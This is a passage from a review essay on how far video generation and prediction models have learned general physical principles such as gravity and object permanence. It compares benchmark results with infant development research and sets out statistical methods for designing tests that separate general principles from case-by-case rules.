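However, the overlap measure can't show whether the models did so. If a model draws a ball half a diameter from its true position, the overlap is only 0.24, even though the ball has persisted. A wide wall hides an object for longer than a thin column does, so an error in speed has more time to shift the object's position. The low score could therefore mean that the object vanished or that it emerged slightly late. Researchers could distinguish these cases by first recording whether the object reappears and then measuring where.

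Accumulated error affects the scores. When Upadhyay and colleagues evaluated 33 frames from Cosmos-1 7B instead of 121, its score rose from 0.56 to 0.73 for the columns and from 0.20 to 0.35 for the wall. Comparisons between principles are even harder to interpret, because high overlap is easier to achieve for an object resting on a table than for one in flight. In a study with 50 people, overlap correlated strongly with ratings of motion quality (0.85), but those ratings also combine several kinds of error.

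### Estimating physical constants

The other part of *WorldBench* measures gravity, friction and viscosity. For gravity, the researchers filmed 17 drops and 34 throws with a checkerboard in view and kept each object at a known distance from the camera. They fitted a curve to its path to find the downward acceleration. On the real videos this gave 9.78 m/s² for drops and 9.85 for throws, close to the true 9.81, so the readout works. They also simulated 30 further clips. These are the average accelerations in the models' continuations, in m/s²:

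| Model | Real drops | Real throws | Simulated drops | Simulated throws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-1 5B | 4.2 | 4.3 | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| Cosmos-1 7B | 3.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Cosmos-2 2B | 8.9 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 13.2 |
| Cosmos-2 14B | 8.4 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Cosmos-2.5 2B | 4.8 | 5.4 | 10.5 | 12.5 |

Gravity accelerates thrown and dropped objects equally, but in real scenes Cosmos-1 7B made thrown objects accelerate twice as fast as dropped ones. The table also shows that accelerations from Cosmos-2.5 roughly double in simulated scenes, while those from Cosmos-2 14B fall by half or more. For gravity, these results contradict Upadhyay and colleagues' conclusion that models perform similarly on real and simulated scenes.

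This competence is patchy, but the models were also unreliable within each setting. Accelerations typically varied by 2 to 5 m/s² around the average, even between clips with the same object and path. Cosmos-2 2B's average of 8.9 m/s² therefore doesn't mean that it consistently makes objects fall at nearly the right rate. The models didn't have to guess the scale, because the opening frames showed enough of the fall to determine its acceleration.

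The models barely distinguished glycerine from corn syrup or honey, although honey is more than ten times as viscous as glycerine. They did better with friction, usually giving rubber more than plastic. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that the models draw uncommon materials as if they were average ones. But the viscosity clips start with a steel ball already sinking at constant speed, so a model that received several frames could get the right viscosity just by keeping the ball moving as before. Its failure shows that it didn't maintain the speed shown in those frames, but reveals little about whether it had learned how honey behaves.

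### Falls from a still picture

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, gave six video generators a rendered picture of a sports ball 0.5 to 4 m above the ground, with a prompt saying that it falls freely. If the ball falls from height $h$ and lands after time $t$, its effective gravity is $g_{\text{eff}} = 2h/t^2$. The averages for the six generators ranged from 1.5 to 2.3 m/s², not far from gravity on the Moon. At 1.8 m/s², a fall from 2 m lasts about 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.64 seconds on Earth.

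The two Cosmos-2 models produced much higher accelerations in *WorldBench*, where they continued a fall that had already begun. Most of the pendulum generators likewise continued a wide swing better than they started one. The formula may also exaggerate the problem. If $t$ runs from the first frame, as the description of the method suggests, any time the ball spends hanging in the air counts as part of the fall. A ball that hung for half a second and then fell 2 m under normal gravity would have an effective gravity of only 3.1 m/s².

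Another possible explanation is slow motion, which is common in online video. If a clip plays $k$ times too slowly, its apparent gravity is $g/k^2$, so a clip slowed by a factor of 2.3 would have an apparent gravity of about 1.8. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested this by estimating one correction factor for each generator from 30 scenes and applying it to the other 45. The average came closer to 9.81, but individual values for Wan 5B still ranged from 1.8 to 49, which rules out a single wrong playback speed. Gravity could still be correct within each clip if the generator slowed every clip by a different amount.

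### The two-ball test

To exclude that possibility, the researchers dropped two identical balls from different heights in the same clip. If both start from rest together, their fall times satisfy $t_1^2 = 2h_1/g$ and $t_2^2 = 2h_2/g$. Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{t_1^2}{t_2^2} = \frac{h_1}{h_2}.$$

The ratio of the two fall times doesn't depend on the strength of gravity. Changing the frame rate multiplies both times by the same factor, and changing the scale multiplies both heights by the same factor, so neither affects the ratios. For example, balls dropped from 1 m and 2.25 m must land at times in the ratio 1 to 1.5, on the Earth or the Moon and at any playback speed.

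Thozhiyoor and colleagues ran the test on 50 scenes, and all the generators departed from the predicted ratio. The researchers also measured how much longer the upper ball took than the lower ball to fall the distance the lower ball fell before landing. This lag should be zero. The next table shows the lags, and its last two rows are for generators after extra training on single drops.

| Generator | Average effective gravity (m/s²) | Average lag (frames) |
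|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-2 2B | 1.85 | −2.8 |
| Cosmos-2 14B | 1.51 | 4.0 |
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 6.7 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | −4.2 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 2.2 |
| Wan 5B, extra training | 6.43 | −1.0 |
| Wan 14B, extra training | 5.51 | 0.1 |

Veo 3's lag is more than a quarter of a second at 24 frames per second. The researchers conclude that the balls accelerate at different rates in the same scene. The test removes the ambiguity of scale and speed, but it can't distinguish unequal acceleration from unequal starting times. In one Veo 3 clip, the upper ball had barely moved when the lower one landed, possibly because it was released late. Fitting an acceleration to each ball's path after it starts to move would settle this.

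The study also claims that larger models are less physically accurate, but the evidence for this is mixed. Wan 14B had a smaller average lag than Wan 5B and almost the same median effective gravity.

### Whether training on single drops carries over

Thozhiyoor and colleagues next trained a small set of additional weights for Wan 5B on 100 rendered clips of a single falling ball. The effective gravity in the model's videos rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s². They then tested the model on scenes that were not in the training clips.

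With two balls, the lags shrank from a range of −35 to 30 frames to a range of −8 to 4. Wan 14B improved similarly. The training therefore did more than speed up every clip by the same factor, because that would not have made the two balls' timing agree. However, each ball repeats the trained event from the same range of heights, so a model could pass this test with either a general law or a good rule for single drops.

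The adapted Wan 5B also did better on 361 real videos of objects falling onto cluttered surfaces, where its overlap with the true object rose from 0.073 to 0.086. This gain is small, but it shows that some of the improvement remains despite a large change in appearance.

Blocks on frictionless slopes are a more demanding test because the correct acceleration depends on the slope's angle $\theta$. It is $g\sin\theta$, which is half of $g$ at 30° and almost equal to $g$ at 75°. The researchers tried 12 slopes and judged the adapted model's motion more realistic, but they published only example frames, not measured accelerations. The blocks would also have looked better if the training had only taught the model to make objects move faster. Accelerations that grew with $\sin\theta$ would be good evidence for a shared principle. A ball rolling across a level floor would be a useful control, because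 it should not speed up.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues suspect that Wan already had the relevant knowledge, since 100 clips were enough to bring it out. But the clips may also have taught it a new pattern for falling balls. Adding the height, the ball's size and the value of $g$ to the prompt didn't help in the same way. Effective gravity rose slightly for Wan 5B and fell for Veo 3 and Cosmos-2 2B.

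### Familiar and unfamiliar tools

A hammer drives in a nail because it is hard and heavy, so another hard, heavy object should work too. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong et al., 2026) builds a benchmark on this idea. Each of its 80 tasks has the usual tool, two unusual tools with the necessary properties, and two without them. A coin can turn a screw, for example, but a sponge can't cut a carrot. If a generator has learned how hardness or sharpness works, it should show the unusual tools succeeding and the unsuitable ones failing.

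The prompts named the task and tool but not the result. Three people scored each video using a checklist, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it separately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the interaction and its outcome, with the people's scores first and Gemini's second.

| Generator | Usual tool | Unusual tool | Unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 72 / 63 | 49 / 40 | 45 / 36 |
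| Veo 3.1 | 80 / 61 | 47 / 48 | 42 / 34 |
| Wan 2.2 | 51 / 49 | 28 / 25 | 30 / 17 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 47 / 45 | 34 / 23 | 20 / 22 |

All four generators did much worse with unusual tools. In one failure, a book that should have driven in a nail went soft as it moved. Li and colleagues conclude that the generators mostly reproduce familiar pairings of tool and task and don't reason about the properties that make a tool work. This would explain the results, but so would trouble drawing unusual scenes. Sora 2's score for showing the right objects in the right arrangement fell from 83% to 53%, a larger drop than in its score for the interaction itself.

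When the researchers included the outcome in the prompt, the scores people gave to videos of unusual tools changed by at most eight points, and they fell for three of the four generators. This information should have helped if the generators had lacked only the knowledge of what would happen, so they evidently also have trouble depicting the event.

### How far to trust an automatic judge

*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 video generators on 436 cases. Each case gives the generator a picture and an instruction, and comes with several questions about what the video should show. One AI model answers the questions from the video, and another marks the answers. The final score gives extra weight to questions about processes and causes. The five commercial systems scored between 32.4 and 39.8 out of 100, with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 the highest. The six open models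 scored between 14.4 and 17.9. The cases also cover human behaviour, logic and the reading of text and data, so the scores don't measure physics alone.

The judge saw only four frames per second. A ball takes 0.45 seconds to fall 1 m, so one or two frames would show it in the air. The judge could see that the ball ended up on the ground but not whether it fell at the right rate.

Wu and colleagues also collected about 6,000 video comparisons made by trained annotators, which they can use to check automatic judges. Agreement with these preferences is only indirect evidence that a judge recognizes bad physics, because the annotators' ratings count reasoning for 40%, consistency over time for 30% and visual appeal for 30%. A judge could agree with them partly by recognizing attractive videos.

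Li and colleagues report that Gemini and people ranked generators similarly in their tool tests. Similar rankings were easy to get because two of the generators were strong and two were weak. To study piecemeal learning, a judge must also accurately measure how much a generator's score changes between settings, and Gemini sometimes didn't. Veo 3.1's score fell by 33 points from usual to unusual tools when people judged the videos, but by only 13 when Gemini did. A researcher who relied on Gemini would have concluded that Veo's competence was much more even.

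Judges may also lack the necessary physical knowledge. Motamed and colleagues chose not to score physics with language models because the models were too insensitive to violations. When Upadhyay and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about short clips, including what would happen next, it answered 50% correctly overall and 40% correctly on object permanence. Predicting an outcome is harder than checking a visible one, and newer judges may be better, but a model that can't keep track of hidden objects is poorly suited to judging object permanence in generated videos.

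### Prompts, training data and unseen knowledge

Ambiguous instructions can lower a score even if the generator's physics is sound. Wu and colleagues tested Sora 2 with brief prompts and with prompts that described the change the video should show. The more detailed prompts raised its accuracy from 35% to 45%, and the open models gained 10 to 15 points. Some of the failures with brief prompts may therefore have come from unclear instructions. But the detailed prompts also supply some of the reasoning, so the gain can't be attributed to reduced ambiguity alone.

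Li and colleagues plausibly assume that training videos rarely show a coin turning a screw, but nobody has counted how many do. If repair videos often show this, a generator's success with the coin would not be evidence that it has learned a general principle. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a generator may make objects fall too slowly after learning from slow-motion footage that falls are often slow on screen.

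One video is also a small sample of what a generator can produce. *GEOPHYS* (2026) generates 16 candidate videos for each Physics-IQ scene and checks each one against the recording to find the best. It then compares that video with the ones automatic selectors choose. A large gap between the average and best candidates would show that the generator can produce better continuations than it usually does. Some of the gap would be luck, since the best of 16 random guesses also beats the average guess.

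Probes have found information about impossible events inside Wan and other generators, so a video with incorrect physics doesn't prove that the generator lacks it. The video does show that the generator failed to use any such information in that scene, and this failure matters to anyone who wants to train robots on its videos, whatever the cause.

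## How infants and networks acquire physical rules over time

Testing a finished model shows what physical knowledge it has, but not how that knowledge developed. Since the 1980s, developmental psychologists have studied how infants acquire physical knowledge, mostly with violation-of-expectation tests. They have found that infants, much like video models, can apply a rule in one setting but not in another. The best-studied of these gaps close by about the first birthday.

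### Height behind screens, in containers and under covers

Adults know that a tall object can't disappear completely behind a short screen or into a short container. *Infants' Knowledge About Occlusion and Containment Events* (Hespos and Baillargeon, 2001) found that infants learn these two facts months apart.

In experiments described in Baillargeon (2002), *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Infancy*, infants watched a gloved hand lower a tall cylinder into a container until only the knob on top showed above the rim. This was possible when the container was as tall as the cylinder and impossible when it was half as tall. Infants aged 4.5 months looked about equally long at both events. Other infants looked longer at the impossible event when the researchers had cut away the bottom and back half of each container, leaving a curved screen. So did infants who saw the hand lower the cylinder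 behind the intact containers, so the containers' appearance hadn't caused the earlier failure. When the cylinder went inside the container, infants aged 5.5 and 6.5 months also failed to look longer at the impossible event, and only those aged 7.5 months did.

Infants take even longer to consider height when researchers turn the container upside down and lower it over the object as a cover. Nine-month-olds noticed when a tall object vanished into a short container, but not when it vanished under a short cover. Infants use height with screens at about 3.5 months and with covers at about 12 months, so they take more than eight months to apply it in all three settings.

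The delay between screens and containers also appears when infants search for a toy. Hespos and Baillargeon (2005), in *Décalage in infants' knowledge about occlusion and containment events*, found that 6-month-olds searched for a tall toy behind a tall screen rather than a short one, but only 7.5-month-olds searched for it in a tall container rather than a short one. The delay is therefore unlikely to result only from how looking times are measured.

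### Rules that improve in steps

Infants' rules for a single kind of event also become more accurate. Baillargeon and her colleagues showed infants a hand releasing a box on or against a platform, and recorded in which cases the infants expected the box to fall.

| Age | What infants take into account | A mistake they still make |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Whether the box touches the platform | A box touching only the platform's side should stay up |
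| 4.5–5.5 months | Whether the box is on top of the platform | A box with only a small part of its base on the platform should stay up |
| 6.5 months | How much of the base rests on the platform | A lopsided box should stay up with half its base supported, even if the larger end hangs off |
| 12.5 months | How the bulk of the box is distributed | |

Infants' early rules can make an ordinary event surprising. Luo and Baillargeon showed 2.5-month-olds a cylinder moving behind two screens joined at the top by a narrow strip. The cylinder should appear in the gap below the strip, but the infants reacted as if they expected it to stay hidden. They seemed to treat the joined screens as one and assume it would hide anything behind it.

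Baillargeon uses this error to argue that infants don't compare each event with a library of stored "videotapes", since a real event should not surprise an infant who has stored real events. However, her argument only rules out comparisons that require a close match. A learner that predicts from the most similar stored case might match the joined screens to a single wide one and make the same error. Kang and colleagues' video generators did something similar when they turned a red square into a red ball.

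Better perception can temporarily make infants do worse. When a hand placed an object behind a transparent screen, 6.5-month-olds correctly expected to see it, 7-month-olds were surprised to see it, and 7.5-month-olds again expected to see it. Baillargeon argues that the youngest infants can't see the transparent surface, so they treat the screen as an empty frame. At 7 months, they can see the surface and apply their rule that screens hide things. By 7.5 months, they have learned that transparent screens are an exception. A correct response at 6.5 months is therefore not evidence that infants understand transparency.

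### General principles or separate rules

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that infants have core knowledge, a few general principles about objects that are present early and do not change radically with age. *Early knowledge of object motion*, a paper from her research group, examines two candidate principles, continuity and inertia (a freely moving object doesn't abruptly change speed or direction). In *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy* (1995), Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues showed 4-month-olds objects that moved either continuously or discontinuously behind two narrow screens. The infants' looking times at displays of one and two objects suggested that they took discontinuous motion as a sign of two objects.

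Some infant abilities seem general from an early age. In *Infants' Physical World*, Baillargeon describes a test in which infants aged 2.5 to 3 months saw a hand lower a cover over a toy duck. The hand slid the cover behind a screen, lifted it across to the screen's other half, slid it out and raised it to reveal the duck. The infants noticed that this was impossible. They apparently expected the duck to move with the cover when it slid but stay behind when it was lifted. Infants don't take height into account in events with covers until about nine months later, yet these infants could already follow an object inside a moving cover. By contrast, Cosmos-Predict1-4B did much worse with moving boxes than with still ones.

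Baillargeon combines the two views by suggesting that infants have general principles of continuity and solidity but apply them only to the information they include when they represent an event. A young infant may represent an object going into a container without representing which of the two is taller. The infant then can't use the principle of solidity to tell that the object doesn't fit. With experience, infants learn which features matter for each kind of event. Infants could therefore have a fully general principle and still fail in many settings.

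If this is right, infants should miss changes in a feature they leave out. Wang and Baillargeon tested this by lowering a tall cover over a short object, then removing the cover to reveal a tall object. Eleven-month-olds didn't notice the change, but 12-month-olds did. Both age groups noticed the change when the cover had gone in front of the object instead of over it.

### Why some settings take longer

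Baillargeon argues that infants can learn that height matters only if they see objects sometimes disappear into containers and sometimes stick out, and can compare the heights beforehand. Heights are easy to compare when someone slides a cup behind a teapot, but parents often put things straight into containers. Width is easier to compare because the object has to pass through the opening, and infants use width with containers at about four months. Infants also rarely see objects fall off supports until they can sit up and put things down themselves, at about six months.

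If missing experience causes a delay, providing that experience should shorten it. Wang and Baillargeon gave 9.5-month-olds three pairs of demonstrations in which a tall cover hid a tall object completely and a short cover hid only part of it. The infants then noticed when a new tall object vanished under a new short cover, even when tested 24 hours later. Infants showed no sign of learning when both covers hid the object completely, or when they couldn't compare the heights of cover and object.

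They also showed no sign of learning when false bottoms made all the covers equally shallow. The outcomes and outside heights were the same as before, but there was no longer a physical reason for the tall cover to hide the object. Baillargeon concludes that infants adopt a pattern as a rule only if they can explain it. But the false bottoms may have contradicted regularities the infants had already noticed, in which case a learner that relied only on correlations might also have failed.

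The delay with containers also depends on how researchers present the event. Goldman and Wang (2019), in *Comparison Facilitates the Use of Height Information by 5-Month-Olds in Containment Events*, turned a box so that its opening faced sideways and held a cylinder upright beside the opening. After the cylinder had gone inside, a hidden experimenter swapped it for one half as tall. Five-month-olds noticed the change, about two and a half months before infants usually use height with containers. But both cylinders could fit in the box, so the infants needed only to remember the cylinder's height, not to know that a tall object can't vanish into a short container. Wang and Baillargeon (2007), in *Detecting impossible changes in infancy*, report that altering the context in other ways can also help infants detect changes they would otherwise miss.

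Researchers still dispute some of the early abilities. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* measured pupil size instead of looking time and found no evidence that 10-month-olds expected a hidden object to be there. *Perception of Size and Mass Relationships of Moving and Stationary Object in Collision Events* found that infants aged 10 to 11 months looked equally long whether or not the distance an object moved after a collision fit the objects' sizes. The age at which infants seem to know a principle therefore depends partly on the test, which complicates any comparison with networks.

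### Coherent theories and knowledge in pieces

A similar dispute concerns adults and older students. In the 1980s, the psychologist Michael McCloskey reported that many students expect a ball leaving a curved tube to keep curving. He argued that people hold a coherent but mistaken theory of motion, much like medieval impetus theory. In this theory, a push gives an object an internal force that keeps it moving and gradually runs out.

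The education researcher Andrea diSessa instead described people's intuitions as "knowledge in pieces". In his account, people have many small intuitions, such as that more effort produces a bigger effect or that motion naturally dies away, and different situations bring different ones to mind. A student who gives an answer that sounds like impetus theory may therefore have put it together on the spot.

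Both accounts allow the student's physics to be wrong, but they predict different patterns of error. A student with one mistaken theory should make the same error in problems that look different, while a student with many separate intuitions should change answers when the situation changes.

Adults can also perform unevenly even when they know a general physical fact. *Cross-linguistic regularities and learner biases reflect “core” mechanics* describes an experiment in which adults watched several rectangles move in and out of containers or behind screens and had to spot small changes in shape. With containers, they detected changes in width better than changes in height, as infants do. With screens, they detected both equally well. Most never noticed that some rectangles went into containers and others behind screens. Their attention depended on the kind of event, even though they presumably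 knew that a tall object can't vanish into a short container.

### The order of support rules in a network

*Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics* (Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz, 2022) tested whether a neural network learns rules about support in the same order as infants. The researchers trained a video predictor on 100,000 short clips of two stacked blocks and tested it after every pass through the data. The network carries a compressed description of the scene from frame to frame. The researchers measured surprise as the difference between the description the network predicted for each new frame and the one it formed after seeing that frame.

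For each rule, the researchers subtracted the network's surprise at a possible clip from its surprise at an impossible one and fitted a straight line to the difference over training. The slopes were 0.390 for contact, 0.261 for type of contact, 0.170 for amount of overlap and 0.059 for shape. The researchers concluded that the network acquired the rules in the same order as children do.

But a steeper line doesn't show that the network learned a rule earlier. Suppose it learns two rules at the same moment, but breaking one changes its description of the scene six times as much as breaking the other. The line for that rule will be about six times as steep. The results also seem to rest on a single pair of clips for each rule.

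A year later, the same researchers reached the opposite conclusion in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz, 2023). They used the same kind of network but tested it on 80 pairs of clips per rule, and this time they counted the pairs in which the impossible clip was more surprising. The network learned three of the four support rules, all at about the same rate. Shape, the last rule that children learn, had the second-highest score.

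They also tested the hypothesis that children's knowledge develops because their mental representations become more complex. To imitate this, they compared fully trained networks that had tighter or looser limits on the compressed description. The order in which the rules appeared still did not match the order in children.

The networks also developed differently from children on other events. They learned three occlusion rules at about the same time, while infants learn them one after another between 2.5 and 3.5 months. In collisions, infants at first expect a struck object to move equally far whatever the objects' sizes. At about 8 months, they expect tall objects not to move, perhaps because the walls and furniture around them don't. The networks never made either mistake.

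The larger test set and the switch from slopes to success rates are more likely reasons for the change of conclusion than the new measure of surprise. The 2023 paper measured surprise from the network's prediction of each image, but repeating the analysis with the original measure made little difference.

Neither experiment recreated the conditions that Baillargeon thinks produce the order in which infants learn the rules. The networks were trained from the start on random arrangements of blocks, including many that fell, while infants rarely see supports fail until they are able to sit up. Neither experiment tested whether a network that used height with screens would also use it with containers, although the corresponding infant finding is the one most relevant to piecemeal learning. The networks were small and were trained only on simple scenes, so the two papers are now mainly of historical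 interest.

### Training on what children see

More recent studies use video from cameras worn by children. Su and colleagues trained a V-JEPA model on such video, and it scored at chance on IntPhys 2. A VideoMAE trained on the same footage did little better. The researchers argue that visual data alone may not be enough to learn intuitive physics, and that children may also need to connect what they see with their own movements.

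This is weak evidence that vision isn't enough. All the models tested scored near chance, so the benchmark may have been too hard to show any benefit from the footage. At ten waking hours a day, the 472 hours amount to about 47 days of experience, less than a 2.5-month-old has had. The recordings also begin when the children are six months old, after infants can already pass many of the simpler tests.

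*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from this kind of video, but on different tests. The model sees one complete frame and 10% of a frame taken up to 0.45 seconds later, and has to fill in the rest of the later frame. The complete frame shows what the objects look like, so the model needs the visible patches of the later frame mainly to work out how things have moved. To find an object's outline without further training, the researchers shift one patch of the object and see which other parts of the picture the model moves too.

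They trained one version on 868 hours of video from 34 children and another on 132 hours from a single child. The table shows the 868-hour version's results and how much of its training it needed to make 80% of its total improvement on each task.

| Task | Result | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which of two points is farther away | Over 90% correct | 4.6% |
| Predicting what happens when a hand moves objects | Near 100% in almost every category | 8.7% |
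| Following points from one frame to the next | Competitive with models trained on labelled data | 17.4% |
| Finding the outlines of objects | Similar to several models trained on labelled data | 69.8% |

The physics task has five categories: whether an object holds together, support when the top object moves, support when the bottom object moves, force transfer and force separation. The single-child version performed about as well as the 868-hour version on most tasks. V-JEPA 2 also scored near 100% in almost every physics category after its usual training, but not after training on the children's video. The same footage can therefore lead to good or poor performance, depending on how a model learns from it and how researchers read out the model's predictions.

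However, the physics test is easy to pass. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer than the earlier frame to the true later frame, and the model is shown where the hand ends up. A model might pass some of the categories just by learning that objects move with the hand touching them. The test also uses only two frames, so it can't measure object permanence, and its results therefore don't contradict those of Su and colleagues.

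Aw and colleagues warn that the order in the table partly reflects differences in how hard the tasks are and how they are scored. They also trained a model on one child's recordings in order of age, with a single pass through the data. It did about as well as the version trained on shuffled recordings, so the model didn't need to see the events in the order the child did.

### What a shared order could show

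Infants learn to use height in stages, and by 12 months they apply it to screens, containers and covers. This doesn't show whether they have one rule or three. Baillargeon cites a study in which 13-month-olds could judge the stability of a stack when they thought it contained two boxes, but not when they thought it contained three. So even at 13 months, infants may not extend a rule to a closely related case.

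Even if a network learned physical rules in the same order as infants, it could be learning them in a different way. A block hovering in mid-air is easier to recognize as wrong than a lopsided block with slightly too little support, so many kinds of learner would probably notice the hovering block first.

Testing whether the same lessons help both infants and networks would be more informative. Six demonstrations taught infants to consider height in events involving covers, but not when the covers had false bottoms. A network that learned equally well with the false bottoms would be relying on the correlation between height and outcome, even if it had acquired every earlier rule in the same order as infants.

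## How to design a test that separates a general principle from separate cases

Each of the studies described so far controls for some causes of uneven scores, but none controls for all of them for a single principle. Xie and Alanwar come closest for object permanence. A fuller test would measure permanence in several settings and check in each that the model can detect and retain the information the task requires. It would then train the model on one setting and measure whether its scores in the others improve.

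### Settings and irrelevant features

An object can pass behind a screen, sit in a box that closes, travel inside a moving box, or leave the frame when the camera turns away. Each situation can involve one object or two, which makes eight settings. The number of objects is a structural feature, because a model that can track one hidden object may still fail to track a second.

The researcher also varies features that should make no difference, such as colour, shape and background, and uses each version equally often in every setting. If most objects behind screens were red and most objects in boxes were blue, errors caused by the colour blue would look like errors caused by boxes. Two colours, two shapes and two backgrounds give eight combinations, so five scenes of each make 40 trials per setting.

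Varying an irrelevant feature can also rule out explanations. Xie and Alanwar varied the radius of their ball from 4 to 32 pixels. From half a second after a moving ball disappeared, the Huge version of V-JEPA 2 favoured "present" in 1–3% of scenes at every size. The model's failure therefore wasn't due to the ball being too small to see.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two clips that look almost the same but require opposite answers. For the moving box, one clip shows the box closing over a ball and sliding away. In the other, the ball rolls out of the picture just as the box closes. The box follows the same path in both clips and then opens. The researcher can combine each beginning with two endings, one with a ball in the box and one without. This produces four versions of the scene, as in *IntPhys 2*, and a model that always gives the same ending a higher surprise score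 will be right only half the time.

*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to about 55,000 multiple-choice questions about videos. Each video is paired with a nearly identical one that has the same question but the opposite answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that always gives the same answer to both videos scores zero, although it would get half of the individual questions right. People scored 92.9%, and the best open-source model at the time scored 40.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Punzo and colleagues adapted this benchmark, called MVP, for their probes.

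A model could still pass some minimal pairs by changing its answer whenever the picture changes. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds control steps, which are as large as the step that changes the outcome but leave the outcome the same. In one task, a box rests at four equally spaced positions near the edge of a table, and only the step from the second position to the third takes it past the point where it should fall. The score is the rate at which a model changes its prediction on that middle step minus the rate on the two outer steps. A model that never changes its prediction, or changes it at random, scores zero on average.

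For the 11 video generators tested, the difference ranged from −0.07 to 0.07, and no value was distinguishable from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which answered in words from the same pictures, changed its answer on 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the outer ones. A permanence test could use the same design by lowering a box with a ball at each of four positions, two inside the box and two outside.

### Checks on perception, bias and memory

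Every combination of setting and features needs a version in which the object stays visible. The object should have the same size, position and lighting as in the hidden version, and the researcher should score both versions in the same way. If the model loses the visible object, its score on the hidden version doesn't measure permanence.

In *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave small networks the positions and velocities of objects, so the networks didn't need visual perception. Their 900 sequences were divided equally among free motion, collisions and occlusion. Including a hidden object's true position in the input can reveal the answer, so one version of the input contained only the object's last visible position and a marker that it was out of sight. Such a test can isolate how a network predicts motion, but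 its result may not hold for a network that learns from pixels.

For each hiding time, the researcher needs a control in which no object ever appears, because a model's bias towards predicting an object can change with hiding time. After one kind of training, V-JEPA 2 favoured "present" in 45% of scenes where a moving ball had been hidden for 1.87 seconds, but it also favoured "present" in 42% of scenes that had never contained a ball.

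The hiding times should be the same in every setting and cover a wide range, for example half a second to three seconds. Short memory would then not explain a large gap between settings at the shortest time.

Changing the frame rate shows whether a memory limit depends on seconds or on prediction steps. When Xie and Alanwar raised the rate from 7.5 to 30 frames per second, each step became a quarter as long, but the Large V-JEPA 2 still lost the moving ball after one step. A researcher who tested only one frame rate might have concluded that this model's memory lasts a quarter of a second.

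The clips may also contain cues that reveal the answer. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) recommends running the same test with a single frame, with shuffled frames and with a shortened context. Shortening the context is a particularly clear check for permanence, because a model that receives only the frames after the box has closed can't know whether the ball is inside. If it scores above chance, the clips contain an unintended cue. In *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals*, Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026) similarly argue that benchmarks should report results on altered inputs alongside the average score.

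### What an average of 75% hides

Suppose two models each complete 40 trials in all eight settings. In each trial, the model has to favour one of two endings, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows their scores with one object and then with two.

| Where the object is | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a screen | 75% / 75% | 100% / 100% |
| In a still box | 75% / 75% | 100% / 100% |
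| In a moving box | 75% / 75% | 50% / 50% |
| Outside the frame | 75% / 75% | 50% / 50% |

Both models are right in 240 of 320 trials, so a benchmark that reported only averages would rank them equally. But the second model makes no mistakes in four settings and is guessing in the other four.

Real scores would be less tidy. With a true success rate of 75%, the standard error of a score from 40 trials is

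$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{40}} = 0.068,$$

or 6.8 percentage points. Even if a model were equally good in all eight settings, its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 20 points through luck. The researcher therefore needs to test whether the scores differ by more than luck would explain. If $\hat p_i$ is the score in setting $i$, $\bar p$ is the average and $n$ is the number of trials per setting, the chi-square statistic is

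$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{n(\hat p_i - \bar p)^2}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

For the second model, each setting is 25 percentage points from the average and contributes $40 \times 0.0625 / 0.1875 = 13.3$, so the total is 106.7. With eight settings and one estimated average, the test has 7 degrees of freedom. If the true success rates were equal, chance would produce a value above 14.1 only 5% of the time. The second model's total is far above that, so its true success rate almost certainly differs between settings.

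The first model's statistic is zero, but this doesn't show that it learned a general principle. It would score 75% in every setting if it tracked all the red balls and guessed about the blue ones. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with the trials grouped by colour, shape and background. If those scores are equal too, the model may have the principle and apply it unreliably.

### Why a correct simulator also fails unevenly

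The test for unequal scores can't show why competence is patchy. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposes that people judge physical scenes with an "intuitive physics engine", a mental simulator similar to those in video games. It starts from an uncertain estimate of the scene and runs approximate simulations of what might happen next. This one model covers five kinds of judgement and also accounts for several human illusions and biases.

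*Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, by Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, describes two sources of randomness in this simulator. People perceive positions, speeds and other properties imprecisely, and the simulated events, especially collisions, vary. Both sources affect some settings more than others, even though the simulator uses the same physical principles throughout.

Suppose a simulator knows that a ball inside a closed box stays inside, but misjudges the ball's position by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the ball's centre is a distance $d$ from the edge of the box as it closes, the simulator correctly judges on which side of the edge the ball is with probability

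$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(d/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let $\sigma$ be 6 pixels. If balls in still boxes are 12 pixels from the edge, the simulator is right 98% of the time. If balls in moving boxes have only just entered and are 3 pixels from the edge, it is right 69% of the time. With 40 trials of each kind, the researcher would usually find a significant difference between the two settings, although the simulator applies object permanence perfectly in both.

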